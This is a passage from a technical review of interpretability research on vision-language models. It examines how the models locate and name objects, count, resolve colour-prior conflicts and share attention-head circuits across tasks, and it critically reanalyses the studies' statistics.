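| LLaVA-1.5-13B, name | 65.3% | 31.4% | 15.1% | 63.9% |
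| InternVL3.5-8B, box | 72.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, name | 83.3% | 33.2% | 23.7% | 83.0% |

Schaumlöffel and colleagues write that localisation suffers more than naming. This is true in relative terms, since box scores lost 83–84% of their original value and naming scores lost 52–67%. In percentage points, though, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more on naming (38.7) than on boxes (29.4).

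Replacing a random 48% of InternVL's image tokens lowered its localisation score by 13.6 points but its naming score by only 1.6. One likely reason is that a few informative tokens can be enough to name a dog, while drawing an accurate box around it requires locating all four edges.

The models can also guess names from the scene. They still listed an object in 27% to 45% of cases after an image editor had removed it from the photograph. Many of the names they still gave without the object's tokens could be such guesses. Schaumlöffel and colleagues built a filtered set that keeps only objects a model identifies in the original photograph and misses in the edited one. But the results in the table can't come from a set filtered with the same question, because LLaVA-1.5-7B named 58.1% of the objects in the unaltered images.

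InternVL receives each photograph as a small overview and several close-up crops. Removing the object from only the overview lowered the localisation score by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when it was removed from only the crops. The crops mattered mostly for small objects. When the object was large, removing it from the crops slightly improved the predicted bounding boxes.

### Does the box depend on how the object's tokens are arranged?

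Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that the decoder places the bounding box around wherever an object's tokens occur, regardless of their order. To test this, they copied random tokens from the object into the area around it, so a copied eye might end up below the mouth. The predicted boxes grew to match the enlarged area in all three models.

Shuffling the tokens within each object had no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes and lowered the 13B model's score by only 1.8 points, as the container account predicts. But InternVL's localisation score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, which is not the slight drop the paper describes. InternVL's tokens may carry more information about their own position, so moving them would give the decoder conflicting evidence. The shuffle could have done extra damage if it moved tokens between the overview and the crops.

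Shuffling all the image tokens reduced localisation to below 5% in every model, but naming barely changed and improved slightly in the LLaVA models. A model can evidently recognise a dog from shuffled tokens, but it needs their original order to locate it.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the decoder reconstructs the layout instead of relying on positions from the encoder, which appears to conflict with the evidence that the encoder supplies left and right. Their probes could predict a token's place in the grid from the encoder's early layers but mostly failed at its output, except near the corners of the image. Accuracy rose again in the decoder, peaking around layer 12 or 13 in the LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL. However, the probes may just have read the decoder's own position codes.

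The shuffling result is better evidence because it shows that these models use token order when they draw boxes. Enhao Cui and colleagues' mirroring experiment showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B relies on its encoder for at least some of its boxes. Mirroring the encoder's code in LLaVA-1.5, or shuffling all of Qwen's tokens, would show whether the models differ or whether each relies on both token order and the encoder.

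### The layers and heads for each task

To find where the decoder uses the object's tokens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to them, four layers at a time. This affected the LLaVA models most in the early to middle layers and InternVL most in the middle to late layers.

They then patched the activations of single heads from a run on a photograph into a run on a copy with the object removed, as Liu and colleagues did for spatial relations. For both tasks, most of the heads that had an effect were in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL.

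Only one or two of the top ten heads for boxes were also in the top ten for names, and the paper concludes that the tasks use largely distinct heads. The top-50 lists are evidence against this, because they shared 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in the 13B model and 18 in InternVL. Two random lists of 50 would share about two, since each decoder has more than 1,000 heads.

The shared heads also weaken the argument that the model identifies an object before it locates it. That argument is based on the finding that disabling the heads most important for names makes the boxes much worse. But if up to 20 of those heads are also among the most important for boxes, disabling them would make the boxes worse whatever the order of the steps. A fairer test would disable only the heads that matter for names and not for boxes.

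The patching covered only the prompt tokens, so it may have missed heads that act while the model is writing the coordinates. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* suggests that these heads are important. It ranked heads by how much they attended to the correct region, measuring attention either from the prompt or from the answer as the model wrote it. Removing the heads identified from the answer did more damage. Across eleven VLMs, disabling the top 20 lowered localisation accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while disabling 20 random heads had little effect.

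### Circuits for single classes in a vision encoder

The experiments described so far take the encoder's output as given. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched two image models for the connections used to recognise a single class, such as zebras. One was ViT-B, a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. The other was OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions, as LLaVA's encoder did. They studied both models outside a VLM.

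Their method, Vi-CD, treats every attention head and MLP as a node in a graph, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into a later one. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly and paired each with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled in the background. They then went through the edges one at a time:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the copy without the object.
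2. Measure how much the score for the correct class changes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the replacement in place and drop the edge from the circuit. Otherwise restore the edge and keep it.

To keep the computation manageable, the method gives all the heads in a layer one shared input. This leaves about 2,000 edges in a model with ViT-B's 12 layers of 12 heads. The background is the same in both versions of each photograph, so the method favours edges that carry information about the object over those that carry information about its usual surroundings.

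In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200) kept almost all of the accuracy. Circuits chosen with integrated gradients needed roughly ten times as many edges to do as well, which suggests that gradient estimates can produce circuits much larger than necessary.

Żukowska and colleagues use "faithful" differently from the work on VLM circuits. They measure how often the circuit for a class gives the right answer on photographs of that class, rather than how much of the logit difference it preserves. A zebra circuit that answered "zebra" for every picture would therefore score 100%. They partly address this problem by joining the circuits for two classes and reporting that the combination can distinguish between them.

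Circuits for similar classes shared more edges. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for one breed of corgi overlapped more with the circuit for another breed than with the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles. A model could plausibly reuse the same parts for fur across corgi breeds, or for barrels across types of gun. Repeated searches for the *same* class also give somewhat different circuits, so the overlaps between classes have to be interpreted with that variation in mind.

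Steering provides some evidence that these circuits influence the model's output. Writing a word such as "orange" on a photograph can make OpenCLIP classify the photograph as an orange. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for this error and subtracted the direction associated with the added text along the circuits' edges. With large text, the share of pictures classified as the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Steering random edges was much less effective.

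### Tracing a caption back to the image

Gemma-3-4B has also been the subject of attempts to follow a word in a caption back to part of the picture. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained a transcoder for every decoder layer, much as Yang and colleagues had done. Each has 40,960 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. They score a feature's contribution to a word as

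contribution = feature's activation × (feature's output direction · gradient of the word's logit)

Adding up the contributions at each image position gives a map of the regions that supported the word. The researchers tested each map by removing the ten highest-scoring patches and measuring how far the word's probability fell. In their examples, the maps mostly marked the object named, and removing those patches lowered the probability more than removing patches chosen by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down an MLP's output without modelling how the MLP computed it. When they paired photographs with questions that don't need an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?", removing the top patches had almost no effect.

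The evidence for these maps is example images. Damianos and colleagues don't report an average effect over a set of captions, so it's hard to say how often the method picks the right region. The features also aren't very specific, as only four of the 40,960 responded to a single word and most responded to more than 20.

They next tested whether the graphs differ when the model describes something that isn't there. They took 150 responses, 100 of which another AI model had labelled as hallucinated, and summarised each graph with five numbers, such as the average length of its paths and how far apart in the text its connected tokens were. A classifier using these numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, which means it ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated response above a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time.

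That is a weak signal. The paper's random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, which suggests how noisy a sample this small can be. The classifier also scores whole responses, so it can't identify which words in a caption the model made up. Its most influential measure, the distance between connected tokens, could depend on the length of the question or answer.

### When the picture contradicts expectation

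*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used 467 pictures recoloured to conflict with what a model knows about an object's usual colour, such as a photograph of a blue strawberry. The study used two questions, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?", and tested Qwen2.5-VL at 3B and 7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and PaliGemma 2 at 3B and 10B.

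The models answered the "usually" question correctly for 92% to 96% of normal pictures but 18% to 56% of recoloured ones, because they tended to name the colour they saw. For the remaining experiments, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures where a model got both questions right, which left between 73 and 212 per model.

They patched each head at the last prompt token by copying its activation from the "usually" run into the "here" run, and vice versa, with the same picture in both. A head's score in each direction was the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closed. They measured this gap using the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the colour shown.

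Most heads scored close to zero. Lietzow and colleagues selected the 2.5% to 4.8% that stood out most and divided them into *promoting* heads, which push the answer towards that of the run they came from, and *suppressing* heads, which push it away. Setting all the promoting heads to zero at once changed most "usually" answers to the colour in the picture but changed few "here" answers, as the first two columns of results show.

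| Model | Heads found by changing the question: "usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed | Heads found by changing the picture: "usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
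| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Removing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of "usually" answers, so the promoting heads' effect is unlikely to come from general disruption. That effect is more concentrated in some models than in others. In PaliGemma 2 3B, one head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of the answers by itself, while none of the 21 promoting heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed more than 9.4%.

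Lietzow and colleagues also distinguish routing heads from writing heads. Routing heads affect which information reaches the answer. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they move attention away from the image when the question contains "usually". In PaliGemma, they attend to the image about equally for both questions but copy different information. Writing heads come later and push the logits towards a particular colour word.

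The writing heads may not be specific to this conflict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's promoting heads include heads 24, 25 and 26 in layer 26. If both papers number heads the same way, these are the three that Che and colleagues ranked highest for counting. They could write whatever short answer the model has reached.

### Is reading the image the default?

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from knowledge instead. Consistent with this, patching the decoder's whole residual stream from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patching in the opposite direction.

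The method used to find the heads may have produced much of the asymmetry, though. It selects heads that behave differently when the question changes from "here" to "usually". Some of these heads probably carry the instruction to ignore the picture, and without that instruction the model would name the colour in the picture. Heads that read the colour from the image might do the same thing for both questions, in which case this search would miss them.

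Lietzow and colleagues checked this by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture from the normal colour to the unusual one. The last two columns of the table show the results of removing the heads they found this way. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the asymmetry reverses, and "here" answers change much more often than "usually" answers. Lietzow and colleagues argue that the visual answers are still more robust, because at most 40.6% of them change, compared with at least 68% of the "usually" answers in the main experiment. But the reversal shows that reading the image also depends on particular heads. That process may be spread across more heads, or the colour may reach the last prompt token through the words of the question, where they didn't intervene. Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing both questions with both versions of each picture, which would separate the effect of the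 instruction from that of the conflict.

The model may also rely on the image more for colour than for other properties. A recoloured strawberry is blue across all its tokens, which gives the decoder strong evidence of the change. Gemma-3-4B counted five fingers, the usual number, on a six-fingered hand, even though the prompt didn't ask it what hands usually look like.

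## Do different tasks use the same circuit?

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, heads 24, 25 and 26 in layer 26 seem to matter both when the model counts dots and when it recalls the usual colour of a strawberry. If a model uses the same parts for many tasks, a circuit found by studying counting may not be specific to counting. Researchers have looked for this by giving a model the same task as an image and as text, and by comparing the parts it uses for different questions about images.

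### One task in two forms

Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks, each with a text version and an image version, for Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. In the text version of the counting task, the model reads a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and counts the trees. In the image version, it is given a generated picture of such objects, which the researchers checked by hand. In the spatial ordering task, the model names the colour of an object at a given position, such as the third of four from the left, in either a rendered scene or a sentence that lists the colours in order. The other three tasks cover arithmetic, facts about well-known people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

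For each version, they looked for the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. The table gives the results for counting and ordering, with circuit size as a share of all the model's components.

| Model and task | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image | Circuit size, text | Circuit size, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, counting | 79.3% | 70.9% | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordering | 86.8% | 74.2% | 2% | 8% |
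| Pixtral-12B, counting | 49.3% | 66.1% | 7% | 20% |
| Pixtral-12B, ordering | 77.4% | 80.6% | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B, counting | 89.3% | 73.4% | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordering | 76.1% | 46.0% | 2% | 7% |

Nikankin and colleagues report average circuit sizes of 7% for text and 15% for images across all five tasks, although the individual sizes they list average about 5% and 13%. They expected larger circuits for images because an image takes up more positions than a short text, and each position has its own components.

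The circuit sizes are also less precise than they look. The paper describes testing circuits in steps of one percentage point, but none of the 30 circuits has a size between 10% and 20%, and eight are exactly 20%. One of these eight, Pixtral's circuit for facts about pictured people and places, has a faithfulness of 94.6%, so a smaller circuit might also have met the faithfulness threshold.

### How much the circuits overlap

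To compare the two circuits for a task, Nikankin and colleagues divided each prompt into the data (the image or the text that replaces it), the question, and the last prompt token. They then corrected the Jaccard overlap for chance:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − overlap of random sets) / (1 − overlap of random sets)

A score of 0 means that the two circuits share no more components than random sets of the same size would, and 1 means that they are identical. The score is the average of the overlap for neurons and the overlap for attention heads, which are calculated separately because neurons vastly outnumber heads.

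The adjusted overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last prompt token. The paper's overall figure of 18% is close to the plain average of these three. If it was calculated that way, the single last token has as much weight as the whole image.

The near-zero overlap for the data is the least surprising result. A word in a list has no matching image patch, so the researchers ignored position and checked only whether the same heads and neurons appeared in both circuits. Even with this looser comparison, the heads and neurons that process the image overlapped with those that process the text no more than expected by chance. The 12% overlap for the question is more surprising because its wording is almost the same in both versions.

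Random sets are a weak baseline, though. A more informative one would be the overlap between two circuits for the *same* version of a task, found with different prompts. Neuron circuits can vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in five text models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. Nikankin and colleagues average their scores over many prompts, which should make their circuits more stable, but some of the difference between text and image circuits could still be ordinary variation between two searches.

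By contrast, *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B share many active neurons when they work on reasoning problems. But a neuron can be active without affecting the answer, so this overlap doesn't show that the models share a circuit. Some similarity is also expected because both models were developed from Qwen2.5 language models.

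### Swapping parts between circuits

Nikankin and colleagues next tested whether components of the two circuits were interchangeable. For example, they took the text circuit for counting and replaced its components at the question tokens with those of the image circuit. They ablated everything else and measured faithfulness on text prompts. They also made the reverse swap and averaged the results, on a scale from the score with random replacement components to the score of the original circuit.

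Swapping the circuit parts that process the question or the last prompt token had little effect in any task. Swapping the parts that process the data lowered faithfulness to about the level of random parts.

Two sets of parts can do the same job even if they barely overlap, provided the model has more of these parts than it needs. Suppose eight heads can each copy the name of the requested object from the question to the last prompt token, and any four are enough to pass the 80% test. The search on text might select heads 1 to 4, and the search on images heads 4 to 7. These sets share only one head, but either can replace the other. Small differences in importance near the cut-off can decide which heads a search selects, even if the model uses all eight for both the text and image versions of the task.

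A successful swap shows that the borrowed parts are enough to produce the answer, but they may not compute it in the same way as the original parts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude from the failed swap of the data parts that these parts have completely different functions, but the failure is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because several steps take place at the data tokens. The model has to recognise a banana from its pixels in one version and from the word "banana" in the other, which plausibly requires different neurons. If it also keeps a tally at those tokens, as Hasani and colleagues propose, the same heads could update the tally in both versions, and the swap would still fail because it brought in the wrong recognition parts.

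### Moving late activations to earlier layers

The swapping results suggested that the models do worse on images because of how they process the data. Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become more similar to the tokens of the matching text as they pass through the decoder. The similarity becomes high only in later layers, when the question and last prompt tokens have already taken most of what they need from the image. To make the more text-like activations available sooner, the researchers used back-patching:

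1. Run the model on an image and save the image tokens' activations at a later layer.
2. Run it again and overwrite the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish, so that the question tokens can draw on the later activations.

This raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. On counting, the gain was roughly 4 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 for Pixtral and 3 for Gemma. On ordering, the gains were 0.6, 4.0 and 1.5 points respectively. The largest reported gain on a non-arithmetic task was 17.8 points, for Pixtral's judgement of mood. Without it, the overall average gain would be about 3.7 points.

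The researchers tried many combinations of earlier layer, later layer and number of layers moved at once, and reported the best one for each model and task. They don't mention using separate prompts to choose it. A gain of 4 points on Qwen2-VL-7B's 383 counting images is only about 16 extra correct answers, and some of that could be luck when the result is the best of several hundred combinations. Seven of the 15 best layer pairs are also outside the range they reported searching. For two tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, the best source was layer 11 of 28, which is not a late layer.

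On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a public set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 4.0 in Pixtral and 4.6 in Gemma. Luck is less likely to explain gains on a test this large, so the effect seems to be real, although these settings were also chosen by a search.

Back-patching sends image tokens through some layers twice, and this extra processing could help even if the tokens don't become more like text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks, where the tokens are already text, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. However, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma already answered 99% of the arithmetic questions correctly in text, and all three models scored at least 97% on the mood task, so accuracy on these tasks could hardly rise. The control would be more convincing on text tasks that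 are as hard for the models as the image tasks. Repeating the back-patching up to ten times usually lowered accuracy, which shows that more processing does not always help.

Text is not always the easier form. Pixtral counted better from images than from lists, so there was no gap to close. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used a shape-counting task that is much easier with a picture. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did about as badly on the text version as text-only models, so learning to use pictures had not helped them with descriptions of the same shapes. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's decoder to turn the description into the activations the picture would have produced, accuracy on the text version improved. This is close to the reverse of back-patching, and it fits the view that the two forms differ mainly in how the model represents the data.

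### Different questions about images

Visual information can take different routes through a model for questions about number and questions about left and right. Che and colleagues found that a count moves directly from the image tokens to the last prompt token. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in the spatial questions it studied, the visual information reached the last prompt token through the text tokens instead.

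*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) estimated how much of the information that predicts LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer comes only from the image, only from the text, or from both. The mix differed between the six tasks tested, but the timing was similar. In every task, the image-only share peaked in the first two layers, and the text-only share began to rise sharply near layer 19. This doesn't show that the tasks used the same heads, because every task has to move information from the same input to the same final position.

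Che and colleagues directly compared the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B across counting, colour and shape recognition, spatial relations, general questions and mathematics. For each task, they mean-ablated one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the logit for the right answer. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the top 20 heads for each pair of tasks.

Counting had an overlap above 0.33 with the tasks that require more reasoning. If two lists of 20 share *s* heads, they contain 40 − *s* different heads in total, so

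s / (40 − s) = 1/3, which gives s = 10

The paper reports that counting shares over 33% of its critical heads, but a Jaccard overlap of one third means that half the heads on each list are also on the other. Two random lists of 20 from the model's 784 heads would share an average of about 0.51 heads (20 × 20 / 784), so chance can't explain the result.

The overlap also depends on the length of the lists. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used the same scoring method on two datasets to select heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. The top head was the same for both, but the lists shared only about a third of their heads when they contained three to eight, and 80% to 85% when they contained 40 or more. An overlap reported for top-20 lists could therefore be higher or lower at another length.

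### Counting heads or answering heads?

Che and colleagues take the shared heads as evidence of a circuit for visual reasoning. A simpler possibility is that many of them help the model produce any short answer. The top counting heads, in layer 26, attend mostly to text and often write the right number directly, so they could rank highly for any task with a similar kind of answer.

The colour results count against this explanation, at least in its broadest form. Naming a colour also requires a one-word answer, but the important heads for colour hardly overlapped with those for the other tasks. Some heads may still specialise in writing numbers, which both counting and many mathematics problems require. MathVista, the mathematics benchmark, also includes some counting problems. Asking the model to read a printed digit would help separate writing numbers from counting, because the task requires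 a number but no counting.

The overlap with colour could also be low because colour questions are easy for the model and several heads carry the answer. Replacing one head would then change little, and the ranking that determines the top 20 may be nearly arbitrary. The strawberry experiment by Lietzow and colleagues used a different task and method, so it doesn't directly conflict with the low overlap, but it does make the heads in layer 26 harder to describe as specific to reasoning.

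Overlap alone can't settle this. Li and Subramani used a more direct test on their text models, with six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They disabled each task's circuit and measured the damage to that task and to the others:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task from disabling its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it from disabling the other tasks' circuits

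Disabling a task's own circuit did only slightly more damage than disabling an unrelated task's circuit when the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with parts chosen by integrated gradients and 5.4 points with another method. For circuits made of single neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

Much of the damage came from MLPs that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 whole MLPs and three heads. Che and colleagues' lists contain only heads, so they may be more task-specific than these circuits. One exception shows that task-specific parts can also exist at this level. Disabling the parts that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

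Che and colleagues don't report a cross-test of this kind for their counting heads. They would have to disable the top 20 counting heads, measure how much accuracy the model loses on spatial questions, and compare that with the loss from disabling the top 20 heads for spatial questions.

### Evidence for specialised heads

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closer to that experiment, but for broader abilities. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, they divided questions about images into steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions. "Low-level visual reception" covers colour, shape, size and position, "high-level visual reception" covers recognising objects and scenes, and "math reasoning" includes counting. For every attention head, they trained a probe to tell steps with one function from steps with the others.

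In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the attention heads linked to a function were linked to more than one. The head rankings for different functions were generally weakly correlated. The model scored 30.0% on low-level vision steps with the top 10% of heads for that function suppressed, compared with 83.2% with random heads suppressed. For high-level vision, the corresponding scores were 73.2% and 84.6%. Suppressing heads linked to the function being tested also reduced performance more than suppressing heads linked to an unrelated one.

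These results support some specialisation, but the method is biased towards finding it. A probe that must distinguish one function from seven others will give a low score to a head that does the same thing for all eight, so that head would not appear on any list, even if it is important to the model's output. Jiang and colleagues also gave each probe the average activation of the head's whole layer, so a high score may partly reflect what other heads in the layer encode.

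The effects on other benchmarks varied widely between models. Suppressing the mathematics heads lowered accuracy on Clevr-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about rendered scenes, from 94% to 0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 93% to 13% in InternVL3-8B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell only from 70% to 59%, and in InternVL3-2B it rose from 20% to 29%. Jiang and colleagues report that the errors were mainly arithmetic and that the model could still recognise what was in the picture. This suggests that the fall to zero happened because the model had lost an ability the task needs, not because it could no longer produce a sensible answer.

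### Training on dots and testing on everything else

If counting shares a circuit with other visual tasks, training a model to count might also improve its performance on those tasks. Che and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 8,000 synthetic pictures. Half the pictures showed black dots and half showed coloured polygons, with one to ten objects in each. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

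The full method has three parts. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to give the right number. In selected layers, a second training objective rewards attention to the objects. The last part sharpens the attention of the routing and aggregation heads without further training.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by an average of 8.36 percentage points on two counting tests it had not trained on, one with generated photographs and one with real photographs from PixMo-Count. It also gained an average of 1.54 points on three general benchmarks: 1.44 on MMMU (exam questions with images), 2.18 on RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes) and 1.00 on MathVista. Qwen3-VL-8B gained an average of 1.93 points on the general benchmarks, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 0.93.

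The counting average leaves out a third set of photographs, CountBenchQA, on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by only 1.64 points. Still, the training did more than teach the models to recognise particular drawings. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on pictures of one to ten objects, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 48.2% on pictures of 11 to 20 dots, and from 10.4% to 18.3% on pictures of 21 to 30 dots.

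Che and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. The last two columns of the table give the average gain over the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Version | Generated photographs | PixMo-Count | Counting gain | General gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.48% | 58.79% | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.78% | 61.67% | 4.59 | 1.03 |
| With attention to objects | 82.34% | 63.32% | 6.70 | 1.40 |
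| With head tuning | 84.83% | 64.15% | 8.36 | 1.54 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about two thirds of the general gain (1.03 of 1.54 points) and 55% of the counting gain. It changed the attention weights in every layer and did not use the circuit analysis.

The objective that rewards attention to objects adds 0.37 points to the general gain. Che and colleagues used their analysis to choose its layers, but the objective acts on attention averaged over all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't test whether they identified the right heads.

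Only the last step targets individual heads, and it adds 0.14 points. That gain seems to include the effect of also adjusting how strongly the heads contribute. Sharpening alone changed the score by 0.10 points at the chosen strength, 0.01 at a higher strength and −0.06 at a lower one. These differences are too small to support a claim about particular heads, especially as the paper averages three training runs without showing how much they varied.

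### Does the improvement come from the shared heads?

The gain from ordinary fine-tuning could still come from shared heads, since training on dots might improve heads that the model also uses for mathematics and everyday scenes, even if the researchers didn't target them. But it could have other causes, such as better attention to small objects or more practice at giving short answers in the requested format. Some of the gain may also be better counting rather than transfer to other abilities, because MathVista contains counting problems.

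As a control, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name colours and shapes. Its shape accuracy rose from 78.1% to 99.8%, but its average score on the three general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points. This is their best evidence against a general benefit of fine-tuning, and it fits the low overlap between the heads for colour and those for the other tasks.

But the control differed from the counting training in more than the task. It used 4,960 pictures instead of 8,000, and each picture showed a single object. The answers were words instead of numbers. The LoRA matrices were smaller and were attached to all the linear layers instead of only the attention layers. Any of these differences could have affected a change of one or two points.

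A more direct experiment would repeat the counting training twice, once with the ten or so shared heads frozen and once with ten other heads from the same layers frozen. If the general gain disappeared only when the shared heads were frozen, that would be good evidence for Che and colleagues' explanation. Counting and other visual tasks depend on many of the same heads, and counting training can slightly improve other scores, but no experiment has yet shown that the shared heads cause the improvement.

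## Do the circuits hold for other images and prompts?

Researchers found the counting heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B using pictures of black dots and a single prompt, and much of the evidence about left and right comes from images of three squares in a row. A model might handle a photograph of a crowded kitchen differently. Patching can't easily show whether it does, because the method needs two images that differ in a single fact, and such pairs of photographs are rare.

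### From squares to photographs

Kelly Cui and colleagues repeated their test on increasingly realistic images. They arranged the squares diagonally, placed their drawn items on 15 real backgrounds, and stitched What'sUp photographs together so that a central object, such as a chair, had another object on each side. As in the earlier result, swapping strips of image tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B changed the answer each time, while swapping only the objects' tokens had a weak or unreliable effect. These pictures are more varied than the originals, but most still show three objects in a row.

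For unaltered photographs they used steering. The photographs came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" They trained probes to read position from the objects' tokens, then tried to strengthen the position signal by adding the probes' directions to every image token:

new image token = image token + α × probe direction

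They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing would therefore score 25%.

The steering corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions. But these figures use the best strength (α) between 1 and 15 for each question, and finding it requires knowing the right answer. The appendix also gives results for one strength per type of question. The last column below shows results when that strength was chosen on some of the errors and tested on the rest, with left-right and above-below questions combined.

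| Errors corrected | Best strength for each question | One strength | One strength, held-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, position directions | 40.2% | 26.8% | 24.2% (15 of 62) |
| Gemma-3-4B, random directions | 9.6% | 7.7% | 11.3% (7 of 62) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, position directions | 54.5% | 42.6% | 34.6% (18 of 52) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, random directions | 13.1% | 13.1% | 17.3% (9 of 52) |

On held-out errors, the position directions make about twice as many corrections as random ones, instead of four times as many. For Gemma's left-right questions there is hardly any difference: the position directions correct 9 of 41 errors, and random directions correct 7. The held-out results are much stronger on the stitched What'sUp photographs, where the position directions correct 58.2% of errors for Gemma and 45.5% for Qwen, compared with 12.7% and 0% for random directions.

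The table also leaves out right answers that steering made wrong. When Kelly Cui and colleagues applied steering at a strength of 6 to all 440 COCO questions, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because steering corrected 22.6% of its wrong answers but made 18.5% of its right ones wrong. Asking the models to reason in words had a larger effect, raising Qwen's accuracy to 75.2% and lowering Gemma's to 46.4%. Gemma often described the positions correctly in its reasoning but then gave the relation for the wrong object.

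The steering may not strengthen the position signal. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the difference between the left and right tokens unchanged. The two directions in a two-class probe also tend to be nearly opposite, so adding both at equal strength would mostly cancel them. The added vector may instead make the model less sensitive to the order of the options, which would correct errors under the strict scoring without improving how well it judges position. Counting how many of the errors were cases where the answer changed with the order would help test this.

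In Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe trained on What'sUp corrected 48.1% of left-right errors on COCO, about the same as a probe trained on COCO itself (47.2%). A left-right probe also corrected 33.3% of above-below errors, compared with 35.2% for an above-below probe and 1.9% for random directions. Kelly Cui and colleagues infer that the model has a shared code for "first" and "second" that works on both axes. However, the left-right probe classified only 60% of the above-below tokens correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so it may correct above-below errors in some other way.

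The test also provides little evidence about Qwen2-VL-7B, the source of most of the patching results, because the model made only 11 errors on 279 COCO questions. Steering corrected three of those errors.

### Dots and real objects

For counting, Che and colleagues compared the 20 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that were most important for black dots with the 20 most important for PixMo-Count photographs. They report a "high similarity" and conclude that the counting circuits are general rather than specific to dots.

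Counting dots and counting objects in photographs would share some top heads even without a general counting circuit. By the same measure, counting shares about half its top heads with tasks that require more reasoning. The overlap between dots and photographs is therefore evidence of a counting circuit only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap between counting and, for example, mathematics. Similar lists of top heads don't show that the heads do the same things in the same order. Che and colleagues traced how information passes from the image tokens to the last prompt token only in images of dots.

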